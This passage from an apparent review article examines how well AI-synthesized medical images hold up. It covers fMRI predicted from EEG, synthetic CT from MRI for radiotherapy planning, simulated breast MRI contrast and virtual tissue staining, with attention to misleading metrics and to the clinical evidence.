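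The results for the task itself are less impressive than they look, because a model can predict the fMRI signal fairly well by detecting from the EEG when the person is imagining movement, which the experimenter already knows. Mehta and colleagues therefore also removed the average response to a trial and tested whether models could predict what was left. Fewer models succeeded at this, which is closer to what a stand-in for fMRI would have to do.

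*EEG-to-fMRI synthesis of task-evoked and spontaneous brain activity*, a retitled revision from January 2026, found that predictions were significantly better when training and test data came from the same session than from different ones. NVCode's score of 0.480 comes from the same scans it trained on, so it probably overstates how well NVCode would perform when a person returns on another day.

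Surrogates do not rule out every false relationship. If someone moves their head in the scanner, the movement disturbs the EEG and the fMRI at the same time. A model that learned to detect leftover traces of movement would outperform the surrogates, but this ability would be useless at a bedside, where there is no fMRI signal for the movement to disturb. Researchers remove such disturbances as well as they can, but all the paired training data still come from inside a scanner, which adds strong interference to the EEG. These synthesizers are mainly meant for use outside a scanner. This distribution shift is difficult to measure because EEG recorded outside the scanner has no simultaneous fMRI for comparison.

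### Why similar images can show different activity

In *From Brainwaves to Brain Scans*, Roos, Fukuda and Cap (2025) describe E2fNet, a model that produces whole fMRI volumes from EEG. They judged it mainly by structural similarity, a score that compares two images in local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 when they are identical. On three datasets, E2fNet averaged 0.605, 0.631 and 0.674 for people whose data it had not trained on, and it outperformed the earlier models they tested.

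An fMRI volume mostly shows anatomy, which stays the same throughout a scan. Brain activity typically changes the brightness at a point by only about one percent. Suppose that brightness has a standard deviation of 20 units between points in the brain and 1 unit over time at each point. A program that ignores the EEG and always outputs the person's average image will have a correlation across the image of about 20 / √(20² + 1²) = 0.999 with every real volume, even though it predicts none of the changes over time.

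E2fNet did not have an average image of each new person, so it could not do this well without using the EEG. But people's brains are alike enough that an image of a typical brain would still score fairly well. Roos and colleagues also scaled each volume separately from 0 to 1 and do not report how well the output follows activity over time, so their scores don't show how much of the similarity comes from anatomy. A simple control would be to give the model EEG from the wrong moment. If the score hardly fell, it would mostly reflect anatomy.

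Roos and colleagues are cautious about these scores. On one dataset, a version of E2fNet that they trained with a discriminator often produced overly smooth volumes with little detail but still scored 0.607. They say the practical value of the synthesized fMRI needs further study.

### When the stand-in beats the real test

Researchers can avoid the problem with similarity scores by testing whether a synthesized signal is useful for a task. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize participants from their real fMRI signals. Its accuracy on later parts of the same scans averaged 79.6% across the eight datasets. When they replaced the real test signals with signals NVCode had computed from EEG, accuracy rose to 82.7%, even though the classifier had been trained on real ones.

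Sun and colleagues suggest that the synthesized signals may keep the stable features that distinguish people while weakening fluctuations that matter less for identifying them. For example, suppose Anna's signal averages 1 and Ben's averages −1, and both fluctuate over time with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that assigns positive values to Anna and negative values to Ben is right 84.1% of the time on the real signals.

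Now suppose that a synthesizer correctly identifies each person from the EEG, but its output has a correlation of only 0.42 with that person's fluctuations. If it outputs the conditional mean, the averages stay at 1 and −1, while the standard deviation of the fluctuations shrinks to 0.42. The same classifier is then right 99.1% of the time, although the output explains only 18% of the variance within either person's signal. The classifier would be right 100% of the time if the synthesizer output only each person's average.

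A synthesizer could plausibly learn to do something like this, because an EEG contains clues to whose recording it is. People differ in skull shape and brain rhythms, and the electrodes never sit in quite the same place. A synthesizer trained on earlier data from the same people can link these clues to each person's usual fMRI pattern. This does not conflict with the data processing inequality, because the information about identity comes from the EEG, which may identify people better than seven fMRI numbers do.

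The comparison between models supports this explanation. All eight generators that Sun and colleagues tested improved identification. The output of one diffusion model had a correlation of only 0.302 with the real signals of known participants, among the lowest of the eight, yet its gain of 2.4 points was the second largest. A generator evidently did not need to follow the real signal closely to produce a good result.

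Sun and colleagues also reversed the test by training classifiers on synthesized signals and testing them on real ones. Accuracy was 1.4 points higher than with real training data. This is good evidence that the synthesized signals contain features that also identify people in real fMRI, and it suggests the signals could be useful as training data. Neither test shows that the signals are accurate from moment to moment. The fluctuations that the synthesizer weakens may be what a doctor needs to see to learn what changed during a seizure or since the last scan.

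### Which uses the evidence supports

The evidence is good enough to use these models for some kinds of research, such as studying how much information EEG and fMRI share and which EEG frequencies predict activity in a given network. Mehta and colleagues' linear models are useful for this because researchers can see which electrodes, frequencies and delays they rely on. Researchers can also check the results against real fMRI from the same sessions.

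Neurofeedback is the most promising practical use of these signals. A person sees a live reading of their own brain activity and tries to change it, for example to recover movement after a stroke. Feedback from EEG is cheap, but Mehta and colleagues cite estimates that the EEG rhythm usually used for this purpose cannot be measured in 15–30% of people. Feedback from fMRI can target a particular region, but every session needs a scanner. A model that uses EEG to predict the fMRI signal from one known region or network could make feedback both cheap and targeted.

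Mehta and colleagues describe earlier controlled research in which people trained with feedback from an EEG-based predictor of activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Participants learned to reduce their amygdala activity compared with a group that received sham feedback, and their emotion regulation improved. The predictor did not need to be right at every moment, because each person practices many times and occasional errors average out. It does need to work for that person, and the two volunteers with almost no significant predictions might have practiced with feedback that was mostly noise. One session with both EEG and real fMRI could identify such people before training starts.

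Using synthesized fMRI for diagnosis has no comparable support. *CATD* reports 99.55% accuracy in diagnosing brain disorders with a model that generates fMRI from EEG, an improvement of 4.10%. As with NVCode's identification score, and for the same reason, this figure does not show that the generated fMRI is accurate. A fair test would compare it with the best classifier that uses the EEG directly. *Mind the State* applied its model to EEG from clinical populations for whom no fMRI was available, so nobody could check the synthesized signals against real ones. The paper calls for validation on larger and more varied datasets before clinical use.

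Synthesized fMRI is even less suitable for mapping a patient's brain before surgery. Surgeons use fMRI to find the areas that control language or movement so they can avoid cutting them. A few millimeters matter, and a tumor may have pushed these areas out of place or changed how nearby blood vessels respond. NVCode's regional averages are too coarse to show where such an area ends. A whole-brain model could draw a sharp boundary, but would tend to put the boundary where it lay in the training participants, most of whom were healthy volunteers in the datasets described here.

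Training on the patient's own data would reduce this problem. *Modeling Spatiotemporal Neural Frames for High Resolution Brain Dynamic* takes this approach because fMRI responses to complex, natural tasks differ so much between people. Its model can also fill in missing volumes between real ones, so the real fMRI constrains the output. But a patient who can provide such training data can have an fMRI scan, which the surgeon can use for the map.

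## CT scans computed from MRI for radiotherapy

An MRI scan contains far more information about a patient's CT scan than an EEG does about fMRI, because MRI and CT show the same anatomy at a similar level of detail. The synthesizer mainly has to estimate how strongly each piece of tissue weakens radiation. Clinicians also have the most experience with this use. Hospitals have treated patients with plans made on synthetic CT, and several products for the pelvis, brain, and head and neck have regulatory clearance.

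### From image value to dose

A CT scanner determines how strongly each point in the body weakens an X-ray beam and reports the result in Hounsfield units (HU). With μ for the attenuation of the tissue:

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ of water) / μ of water

Water is 0 Hounsfield units (HU), air is about −1000, and dense bone can exceed 1000. Tissue at 30 HU weakens the scanner's beam 3% more than water does.

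Most radiotherapy uses X-ray photons with far more energy than those from a CT scanner. At these energies, photons interact mainly with electrons, so the planning software needs the tissue's electron density, the number of electrons per cubic centimeter. Hospital staff scan blocks of known materials and make a calibration curve that converts Hounsfield units into electron density. The software then follows each beam through the body, adds up the density along its path and calculates the dose at every point. An incorrect density at one point therefore affects the calculated dose everywhere behind it.

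The MRI signal comes from hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water and fat, and its strength does not depend on electron density. Dense bone and air both give almost no signal, so both look black, although their CT values can differ by 2,000 HU. A synthesizer has to tell them apart by position and shape, for example by treating a black ring around the brain as skull and a black pocket behind the nose as air. This works less well in the sinuses, where thin bone and air lie side by side, and it can fail when surgery has changed the anatomy. *Challenges and opportunities in the development and clinical implementation of artificial intelligence* (Villegas, Dal Bello and colleagues, 2024) mentions one possible remedy, MRI sequences that pick up the very brief signal from bone.

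### Why protons are less forgiving than photons

The dose from a photon beam falls gradually, by roughly 4 or 5% for each centimeter of tissue. Some hospitals instead use protons, which release much of their energy near the end of their path and then stop. This spares the tissue behind the tumor, but only if the protons stop in the right place.

Where they stop depends on the tissue's stopping power, the energy a proton loses per centimeter, which planners also derive from CT values. Suppose the true stopping power along a 10 cm path is 3% higher than the synthetic CT implies:

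error in range = 0.03 × 10 cm = 0.3 cm = 3 mm

If the tissue's true stopping power is 3% higher than the value computed from MRI, protons meant to travel 10 cm stop 3 mm short, and the far edge of the tumor gets little or no dose from that beam. If it is 3% lower, they travel 3 mm too far, perhaps into the spinal cord. In a photon beam, an unexpected 3 mm of tissue changes the dose behind it by only about 1.5%.

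The direction of the errors also matters. Two synthetic CTs can have the same mean absolute error of 50 HU but give different doses. If the values along the beam are alternately 50 HU too high and 50 HU too low, the errors cancel and the dose is right. If every value is 50 HU too high, the software overestimates density by about 5%, which adds up to 5 mm over a 10 cm path. Villegas and colleagues note that the mean error, which keeps the plus and minus signs, corresponds better to how tissue weakens a beam. However, large local errors can cancel and leave the mean error near zero.

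### The gamma pass rate

To test a synthetic CT, researchers usually calculate the dose from the same beams on both the synthetic and the real CT and compare the two results point by point. A simple subtraction would be too strict where the dose changes steeply, since a harmless shift of half a millimeter could produce a large difference. The gamma index therefore allows for small errors in both dose and position. With tolerances of 2% and 2 mm, its value at a point is:

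γ = the smallest value of √[(distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 2%)²]

The program searches the real-CT dose around that point for the best match to the synthetic-CT dose at the point. The point passes if γ is at most 1. If the dose is 3% off at the point but only 1% off 1 mm away, γ is at most √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, and the point passes. At the end of a proton beam that stops 3 mm short, the nearest matching dose is 3 mm away, so γ is about 1.5 and the point fails. The 1.5% photon error gives a γ of at most 0.75 and passes.

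The gamma pass rate is the percentage of points that pass the gamma test, often counting only those that receive at least 10% of the prescribed dose. It does not show where the failures are, so a plan with a 98% pass rate could have all its failing points at the edge of the tumor.

The pass rate also depends heavily on the tolerances. Kazemifar, McGuire and colleagues (2019), in *MRI-only brain radiotherapy*, tested an early synthesizer on 14 patients with brain tumors. For the same plans, the average pass rate was 99.2% with tolerances of 2% and 2 mm but 94.6% with tolerances of 1% and 1 mm. Spadea and colleagues warn that pass rates are hard to compare between studies because they also depend on the spacing of the points and the minimum dose counted.

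### SynthRAD2025

A public competition avoids this problem by giving every team the same patients and tests. SynthRAD2025 is the largest so far for synthetic CT, and *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. The organizers collected data on 2,362 patients from five university hospitals in the Netherlands and Germany, covering the head and neck, the chest and the abdomen.

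One task was to turn MRI into CT, with 890 pairs of scans. The other was to turn cone-beam CT into standard CT, with 1,472 pairs. Cone-beam CT is a quick X-ray scan that staff take on the treatment machine to position the patient. Scattered X-rays make its values too unreliable for dose calculation, but unlike MRI, it records how tissue weakens X-rays. This probably explains why the results were better in the second task.

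For each test patient, the organizers used the real CT to make a nine-beam photon plan and a three-beam proton plan, then recalculated the dose from both on the synthetic CT. For comparison, they scored a CT with every point inside the skin set to 0 HU, the value for water.

| Task and method | Mean absolute error (HU) | Photon pass rate | Proton pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, ranked 1st | 64.8 | 98.3% | 84.0% |
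| MRI, ranked 11th | 134.1 | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| MRI, ranked 12th (last) | 145.8 | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| MRI, all water | 309.3 | 78.1% | 59.6% |
| Cone-beam CT, ranked 1st | 48.3 | 99.3% | 88.6% |
| Cone-beam CT, ranked 13th (last) | 153.9 | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| Cone-beam CT, all water | 309.0 | 76.4% | 59.1% |

The top six MRI methods reached pass rates of 98.1 to 98.9% for photons and 79.2 to 84.6% for protons. In the cone-beam task, the top four methods exceeded 99% for photons and reached 86.4 to 88.6% for protons.

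The lowest-ranked cone-beam method had half the image error of the all-water body, but its photon pass rate was no better (76.1% against 76.4%). Its image error had a standard deviation of 107 HU between patients, against 13 HU for the top-ranked method, so it probably did well for some patients and very badly for others.

Of the last two MRI methods, the one with better image scores had lower dose pass rates. The 12th-place method had higher structural similarity than the 11th (0.825 against 0.788), and automatically drawn organ outlines on its images matched those on the real CT more closely. Yet its photon pass rate was 11 points lower, and its proton pass rate was below that of water. CT values that were consistently too high or too low could explain this, but the competition did not score signed errors, so the cause is uncertain.

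Most synthesizers in the competition were ordinary networks that make a single prediction. The diffusion and flow models, three in each task, generally had lower photon pass rates. This agrees with Rassmann and colleagues' finding that drawing random samples brings no systematic benefit in this kind of translation, though three entries per task are too few to be conclusive.

### Where the errors are

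The remaining errors were concentrated at the boundaries between air and tissue and around bone. In the chest example that Rogowski and colleagues show, all three leading methods had their largest errors in bone and in the lung, which is mostly air and gives little MRI signal. Breathing makes the task harder because it puts the lungs and nearby organs in different positions in the two scans. Results for the head and neck were the most consistent, but in the MRI task they were clearly worse for patients from one of the three hospitals that supplied head and neck scans. Differences in scanners, imaging settings or types of patient could have contributed.

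Errors of this kind affect proton therapy most. If a synthesizer puts soft tissue where there is a 1 cm pocket of air, the plan includes nearly 1 cm of stopping material that isn't there. The planner then gives the protons too much energy, and they overshoot by almost that distance. The dose from a photon beam through the same spot would be off by 4 or 5%, and the other eight beams would mostly miss the spot.

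The proton results probably look worse than they would in practice, for two reasons. First, the competition's proton plans did not include robust optimization, which hospitals normally use to choose beams that still cover the tumor if the range or the patient's position is slightly off. Second, because patients move between scans, the organizers warped each test patient's real CT to fit the MRI or cone-beam CT. Where the warping was imperfect, the scoring counted the mismatch as the synthesizer's error.

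In a smaller experiment, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge Models*, tested a synthesizer on 12 patients from a single proton therapy center. Its image error was 72.3 HU, slightly worse than the SynthRAD2025 winner's, but its proton pass rate was 95.5% at the much stricter tolerances of 1% and 1 mm. The strong dose result more likely comes from the patients, the plans and the alignment of the scans than from a better synthesizer.

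### Whether a better image gives a better dose

SynthRAD2025 followed a 2023 competition that covered the brain and pelvis and used data from three Dutch hospitals (Thummerer, van der Bijl and colleagues, 2023, *SynthRAD2023 Grand Challenge dataset*). Rogowski and colleagues report that the 2023 results showed a negligible correlation between image similarity and dose accuracy, so a developer could have learned almost nothing from image scores about which synthesizer gave the most accurate dose.

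The 2025 results are more encouraging. In the MRI task, the rank correlation between mean absolute error and pass rate was −0.50 for photons and −0.52 for protons, so more accurate images tended to give more accurate doses. The correlation was stronger in the cone-beam task, at −0.81 for photons and −0.71 for protons, and structural similarity had a correlation of 0.80 with the photon pass rate. Rogowski and colleagues conclude that the strength of the link depends on the type of source scan.

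These correlations cover methods of very different quality, which makes a link easier to find, but they are less useful for choosing between good synthesizers. Among the top six MRI methods, image error ranged from 64.8 to 83.3 HU while photon pass rates differed by less than one percentage point, and the method with the highest pass rate had only the third-lowest image error. Li and colleagues found the same for protons, where three types of synthesizer had image errors from 72.3 to 80.4 HU but pass rates between 95.3 and 95.5%.

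Another dose score in SynthRAD2025 had almost no correlation with any other score, including the gamma pass rate. It combined differences in dose to the tumor region and to the three nearest organs. Rogowski and colleagues suggest that it measures aspects of a plan that the other scores don't. It may also be noisy, because it divides each difference by the dose on the real CT, so a trivial change in an organ that receives little radiation can look large.

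The teams had little opportunity to optimize for dose accuracy because the public leaderboard showed only image and outline scores during development, and dose accuracy counted only in the final ranking. Rogowski and colleagues recommend training synthesizers directly on measures that matter for treatment.

### Experience with patients

Competitions use data from past patients, but several hospitals have treated people without using a real CT for planning. In *MR-PROTECT* (Persson, Jamtheim Gustafsson and colleagues, 2020), a Swedish hospital used synthetic CT from a commercial product to plan prostate radiotherapy for 40 men. Each man also had a real CT, but the planners could not see it until they had approved the plan. Staff then recalculated the dose on the real CT before treatment began.

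The hospital treated 39 of the 40 this way. The other man was too large for the area the MRI scan covered, so part of his body outline was missing. The average dose to the target region differed by at most 1.2% between the two scans. In three men, some other dose values differed by more than 2%. Their real CTs showed gas in the rectum next to the prostate. When Persson and colleagues replaced the gas with water and recalculated, all the differences fell below 2%. Gas moves between scans, so the differences need not have been synthesis errors, but a synthesizer that failed to reproduce gas would produce the same pattern.

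The trial also shows how a human judgment can look like a measurement. Doctors had placed three gold markers in each prostate so that staff could line up the patient before every session. Gold gives no MRI signal, so staff marked the positions by looking for small dark spots. The software then drew bright markers at those positions on the synthetic CT. The largest error in the markers' relative positions was 2.2 mm. If someone had mistaken another dark spot for a marker, the synthetic CT would have shown a convincing marker in the wrong place.

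Persson and colleagues did not enroll men with metal implants in the pelvis. Clinics that enrolled them had more failures. Persson and colleagues describe one earlier group in which 16 of 200 patients needed an additional CT, and another in which 6 of 48 had to return to the usual procedure, four because of hip implants and two because of obesity. *A Multi-center Prospective Study for Implementation of an MRI-Only Prostate Treatment Planning* reports that all 25 patients in its main phase, none of whom had hip implants, received MRI-only treatment. These success rates therefore depend partly on which patients were eligible.

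The clearest reported hallucination occurred in a study of brain radiotherapy. In *Prospective Clinical Feasibility Study for MRI-Only Brain Radiotherapy*, Lerner, Medin and colleagues (2022) planned treatment for 21 people with glioma, a type of brain tumor, and treated 20 of them from MRI alone. In the remaining patient, surgeons had earlier injected a substance to stop bleeding. The substance gave no MRI signal, and the synthesizer rendered the dark area as bone, making the skull next to the tumor appear up to 5 mm too thick. The team measured the error by comparing the synthetic CT with a real one, and returned the patient to the usual procedure without delaying treatment.

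A later analysis found no clinically important effect on this patient's dose, and a rough calculation shows why. Dense bone has about 1.6 times the electron density of water, so 5 mm of false bone adds the equivalent of about 3 mm of tissue. This changes the dose from a photon beam by about 1.5%, and the machine treated the patient from many directions, most of which missed the false bone. A proton beam through the false bone would have gone about 3 mm too far.

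Experience with other parts of the body is more limited. In *Evaluation of MRI‐only based online adaptive radiotherapy of abdominal region on MR‐linac*, Nousiainen, Valdes Santurio and colleagues studied the abdomen using a treatment machine with a built-in MRI scanner. Average dose differences were below 1% for all targets and most organs. Three team members worked for the synthesizer's manufacturer.

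### Commissioning and routine checks

Before a hospital uses a synthesizer, its medical physicists have to commission it by testing it on their own scanners and patients and deciding which errors to accept. A common limit is a dose difference of 2%. Korsholm, Waring and Edmund (2014), in *A criterion for the reliable use of MRI-only radiotherapy*, proposed a statistical test for such deviations after recalculating approved CT plans for 57 patients on MRI scans with corrected densities. Lerner and colleagues set stricter limits, requiring target doses within 1%, bone edges within 1.5 mm, and patient positioning within 1 mm of what the real CT would have given.

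The most useful comparison of commercial products is MESCAL, which Cusumano, Maspero and colleagues (2026) describe in *Standardizing MRI-only radiotherapy commissioning*. They ran four products licensed for clinical use on MRI scans from 16 brain and 16 pelvic patients. A plan was acceptable if dose differences were below 2% and its gamma pass rate reached 95% at 2% and 2 mm. Six of 43 pelvic plans (14%) and nine of 39 brain plans (23%) failed. Dose differences were still fairly small, at most 3% in the pelvis and 4% in the brain.

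This result for the brain is worse than the one Lerner and colleagues obtained. They used one product on scanners at their own hospital, where they had already validated it, and a script checked the MRI settings for every patient. MESCAL combined several products with scans from two centers. Its results suggest that a license or good results elsewhere cannot replace local testing.

Hospital physicists can also use MESCAL as a benchmark by running their own product on the same patients and comparing the results with published tolerance ranges. The required range for each measure runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the acceptable plans, according to a conference abstract published by the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO, 2026). By design, about a tenth of acceptable plans fall outside the range on any one measure, so a result outside it warrants investigation but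 does not prove a fault.

Professional guidance is still incomplete. Villegas and colleagues report that participants in an ESTRO workshop saw the lack of agreement on commissioning and quality checks as the main obstacle to wider use. They recommend a risk analysis involving everyone from the booking staff to the doctors, a clear rule for when to order a CT, and new comparisons with real CTs after every hardware or software update. They also ask manufacturers to describe their training patients, including weight, age and previous surgery, so that hospitals know which patients the product suits.

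Physicists normally test a whole treatment procedure on a phantom, an object that stands in for a patient. No commercial phantom can currently do this for synthetic CT, because synthesizers have learned from human bodies and cannot produce a suitable CT from these objects. Checks on individual patients are therefore especially important, and Villegas and colleagues compare several:

- Staff can recalculate the dose on the cone-beam CT from the first session. This is a real X-ray image of the patient, but it covers a limited area, its values need correction, and it is available only once the patient is on the treatment couch.
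- They can assign one standard density each to bone, fat, air and other tissues and recalculate. This can reveal large errors before treatment, but it requires someone to outline each tissue.
- They can run a second, independent synthesizer. Two networks may respond differently to something unfamiliar, such as an unexpected metal implant, but a distortion in the MRI scan will affect both.
- If these checks fail or the image looks wrong, they can take a real CT.

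On treatment machines with built-in MRI, staff may adapt the plan while the patient waits, which leaves little time for such checks. Villegas and colleagues cite *An ESTRO-ACROP guideline on quality assurance and medical physics commissioning* (Tanadini-Lang, Budgell and colleagues, 2023) for the advice to inspect each new density map by eye.

### Why photon planning is a favorable case

*A review of substitute CT generation for MRI-only radiation therapy* (2017) reports that doctors planned precise brain treatments on MRI for decades by treating the whole head as water. The review questions this practice because more realistic densities improve accuracy, but it also finds that a single density for each broad tissue type is probably good enough for the brain and some other sites. Most soft tissue is close to water in density, and the MRI scan shows the body's outline. The synthesizer therefore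 starts from a fairly good approximation, as the all-water body's 78% photon pass rate shows.

The calculation is also forgiving, because scattered errors along a beam partly cancel and a local error affects only some of the beams.

Another advantage is that hospitals can catch errors before they do much harm. Treatment is often spread over many sessions, and many machines take a real X-ray image at the first one. A large dose error found then has affected only a small part of the treatment, and the hospital can still order a CT. Early detection helps less in short treatments with a high dose per session.

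The usual two-scan procedure has its own alignment error, and Persson and colleagues cite 1.7 to 2 mm for the prostate. Accepting a dose error of about 1% to avoid it is probably worthwhile, particularly when the tumor lies close to a sensitive organ. For head and neck cancer, Lauwers, Capala and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated MR-only radiotherapy outperforms CT-based radiotherapy and decreases hands-on time* that an automated MRI-only procedure did better than the CT-based one and saved staff time. But nearly all the evidence concerns doses, positions and workload rather than whether patients live longer or have fewer side effects. Villegas and colleagues found too few prospective studies to judge the overall benefit of replacing the planning CT.

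## Contrast agents, tissue stains and tracers simulated by software

A synthesizer that computes a CT scan for radiotherapy mostly fills in ordinary anatomy. People's skulls are much alike, so a typical bone density is a good guess for nearly everyone. But staff add contrast agents, tissue stains and radioactive tracers to a patient or specimen to show something that would otherwise be hard or impossible to see, often the disease itself.

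A contrast agent leaks out of the abnormal blood vessels that tumors grow, which makes the tumors light up on the scan. A stain colors certain parts of cells or attaches to one particular protein. A PET tracer collects at its target, such as the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease. To simulate any of these tests, a synthesizer has to infer where the substance would have gone, using a measurement made without it. A typical value is a poor guess because doctors order the test to find out whether the patient differs from the typical one.

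The simulation can work better when the disease leaves more of a trace in the source measurement. A 2D mammogram computed from a 3D X-ray scan of the breast is an easy case, since the 3D scan already shows the lesion. A breast tumor usually leaves some trace on an MRI scan taken without contrast, but the deposits of Alzheimer's disease leave almost none.

### Breast MRI without the injection

Doctors use contrast-enhanced breast MRI to measure tumors before surgery, follow treatment and screen women at high risk. The usual agents contain the metal gadolinium, which some patients, including pregnant women, should avoid. Joshi and colleagues built a synthesizer that takes a pre-injection MRI slice and a chosen time after injection. It predicts only the enhancement, meaning the change the agent would have caused by then, and adds this to the original slice, so the rest of the anatomy stays in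 place.

Similarity metrics barely reflect whether synthesizing contrast images works. The unenhanced slice had a structural similarity of 0.70 to the real contrast image, and the synthesized slice had 0.71. An older model, pix2pix, scored 0.73, but a program that outlines tumors did worse on pix2pix's images than on the unenhanced ones.

The improvement in outlining described earlier came from a program trained on unenhanced images. Joshi and colleagues also trained a second program on real contrast images and ran both on 300 test patients:

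| Images | Overlap, program trained on unenhanced images | Overlap, program trained on real contrast images | Tumors that both programs missed completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unenhanced | 0.49 | 0.17 | 79 |
| Synthesized | 0.60 | 0.51 | 29 |
| Real contrast | 0.63 | 0.68 | 16 |

With the first program, synthesized contrast looks nearly as good as real contrast (0.60 against 0.63), but that program was trained without any contrast images. The second program is closer to what a hospital would already have, and the gap between synthesized and real contrast was much wider for it. It missed 82 tumors completely on the synthesized images and 40 on the real ones. On scans from a Swedish hospital that had supplied no training data, its overlap was 0.43 on synthesized images and 0.60 on real ones.

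Four breast radiologists with 5 to 15 years of experience also reviewed the synthetic images. Each assessed the same 40 patients, chosen so that half the tumors were small, half were irregular and half were slow to reach peak enhancement. The radiologists viewed the synthetic and real images side by side and judged what would have changed if they had relied on the synthetic ones. They reported a major change, one that would affect the diagnosis or the patient's management, in 48 of the 160 assessments (30.0%). They reported a minor difference that would not affect management in 55 (34.4%) and no change in 57 (35.6%).

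Joshi and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images would have supported the same management decisions in 70% of cases. About half of that 70% are assessments in which the radiologist noticed a diagnostic difference. The radiologists also knew the right answer when they made these judgments. A doctor with only the synthetic image would not know which features to discount, so the true rate of changed decisions could be higher.

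The favorable interpretation rests partly on how much radiologists disagree about real images. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For lesion type, a radiologist's descriptions of the real and synthetic images agreed with a kappa of 0.72, while different radiologists' descriptions of the same real images agreed with a kappa of only 0.43. Shape, margins and enhancement showed the same pattern. They infer that synthesis adds less variability than disagreement between radiologists does. However, one person's descriptions tend to be more consistent than four people's, whether the images are real or synthetic. A fairer comparison would have one radiologist describe the same real image twice.

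The real images did not score well either. On five-point scales, they averaged 2.81 for quality and 2.71 for how natural the rise and fall of enhancement looked, compared with 2.37 and 2.27 for the synthetic images. The researchers had resampled and cropped the scans for the synthesizer, which may have lowered the scores. If so, real contrast images would give radiologists a larger advantage in normal practice.

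Effects on management were more likely to be large when a case was complex or the image looked artificial, and less likely when the radiologist was more experienced. Tumor size and shape made no statistically clear difference, but 40 patients are too few to rule one out. Joshi and colleagues still list small lesions among the weak points, along with non-mass enhancement, in which contrast spreads through tissue without forming a distinct lump.

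All four radiologists reported a major change for the same four patients. For three of them, the synthetic image was visibly poor, which would at least have warned a doctor. For the fourth, the synthetic image looked as good as the real one and showed a tumor of the same type and appearance, but in the wrong place. A surgeon relying on that image could have operated on the wrong part of the breast.

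The radiologists thought that surgical planning still needs real contrast but that synthetic contrast might eventually help in screening. The study offers little support for that second use because it did not test benign lesions. Most women who attend screening have no cancer, and a synthesizer trained on cancer patients might highlight a harmless lump as if it were malignant.

For a woman who cannot have gadolinium, the alternative to a synthetic image is the unenhanced scan alone. The outlining results suggest that synthesis could help her, since it reduced the number of tumors both programs missed from 79 to 29. But the reader study did not compare radiologists' decisions from the unenhanced scan with and without the synthetic image, so it is uncertain whether radiologists would benefit as the programs did.

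### Stained tissue without the stain

Virtual staining starts from a more informative input than simulated contrast does. Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so a laboratory usually adds hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which color cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink. The nuclei are already in the unstained slice and affect how it responds to light, whereas a tumor takes up contrast only after the agent is injected.

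To build a virtual stainer, researchers photograph an unstained slice of tissue by its autofluorescence, the faint glow that tissue gives off under certain colors of light. A laboratory then stains and scans the same slice. Software aligns the two images to within a pixel, and researchers train a network, usually with a discriminator, to turn the first image into the second. For a new patient, the laboratory needs only the autofluorescence image. It can produce several virtual stains from one slice and keep the tissue for other tests, which is valuable when a biopsy is only a few millimeters long.

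*Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies* (Li, Pillar and colleagues, 2025) tested virtual staining on biopsies taken to check for organ transplant rejection. Three pathologists rated the quality of virtually and chemically stained slides without knowing which was which, and saw the two versions of each case at least three weeks apart. Their rejection diagnoses from the two stains agreed in 82.4% of lung samples and 91.7% of heart samples. Pathologists sometimes disagree about chemically stained slides too, so the virtual stain did not necessarily cause all the differences.

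*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Virtual Histopathology*, a small study of skin cancer, compared chemical H&E with virtual H&E from a laser microscope that records how unstained tissue absorbs light. Diagnoses from the two kinds of image agreed 95.5% of the time. As a baseline, different pathologists looking at the chemical images agreed 92.9% of the time, so virtual staining added no detectable disagreement. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that pathologists recognized, was also nearly identical, at 96.7% with virtual stains and 95.6% with chemical ones. But the study had only 16 specimens, three of them benign, so it provides very little evidence about how often virtual staining would make healthy skin look cancerous.

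Many other evaluations test whether the images look right, which is easier to achieve. In *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025), pathologists made 30 judgments on virtual images and 30 on chemical ones. They judged the virtual images to be chemical 18 times and virtual once, and were unsure the other 11 times. Their answers for the chemical images were almost the same. This is good evidence that the virtual images look realistic, but it also means the pathologists could not tell when a virtual stain had left something out.

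In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) produced faulty images by stopping a model's training early, and mixed them with images from well-trained models. Three pathologists rated the images without seeing the chemical stain. They rejected the blurred or oddly colored images but accepted some incorrect ones that looked well stained. In two kidney images they accepted, several nuclei were missing from the structures that filter blood and from the nearby tubules.

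In one case, a lung transplant patient's chemically stained slide contained a dense cluster of immune cells, which suggested rejection. A poorly trained virtual staining model left out many of these cells, but its image still looked well stained. Huang and colleagues warn that a pathologist could have read it as "non-rejection", and the patient might then have gone untreated. A well-trained model reproduced the cells, and its image led to the same diagnosis as the chemically stained slide. The results show that a pathologist's approval of an image is weak evidence of its accuracy, but they do not show how often a finished product would fail this way, because the team made the faulty models on purpose.

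Immunostains, which attach to a single protein, are harder to simulate because a cell's appearance may reveal little about which proteins it contains. *Deep learning-enabled virtual multiplexed immunostaining of label-free tissue for vascular invasion assessment* (2025) simulated a stain for the cells that line blood vessels, which helps pathologists see whether a tumor has grown into a vessel. Three pathologists compared virtual and chemical images without knowing which were which. The virtual stain was sometimes cleaner, but in one case it marked only occasional vessel cells where the chemical stain marked many. Such an omission could hide a vessel that a tumor has invaded. According to the published version, all 85 image pairs came from 12 small tissue samples, so they provide less independent evidence than 85 separate samples would.

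Some synthesizers start from an H&E image that the pathologist already has. In *Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN for high-fidelity virtual p16 and Ki-67 staining*, two pathologists graded precancerous changes of the cervix with an accuracy of 0.682 from H&E alone and 0.746 with virtual immunostains added. By the data processing inequality, the virtual stains cannot have contained any information about the patient that was missing from the H&E slide. They may have usefully drawn attention to features the pathologists had overlooked, but a real immunostain would have measured the proteins themselves.

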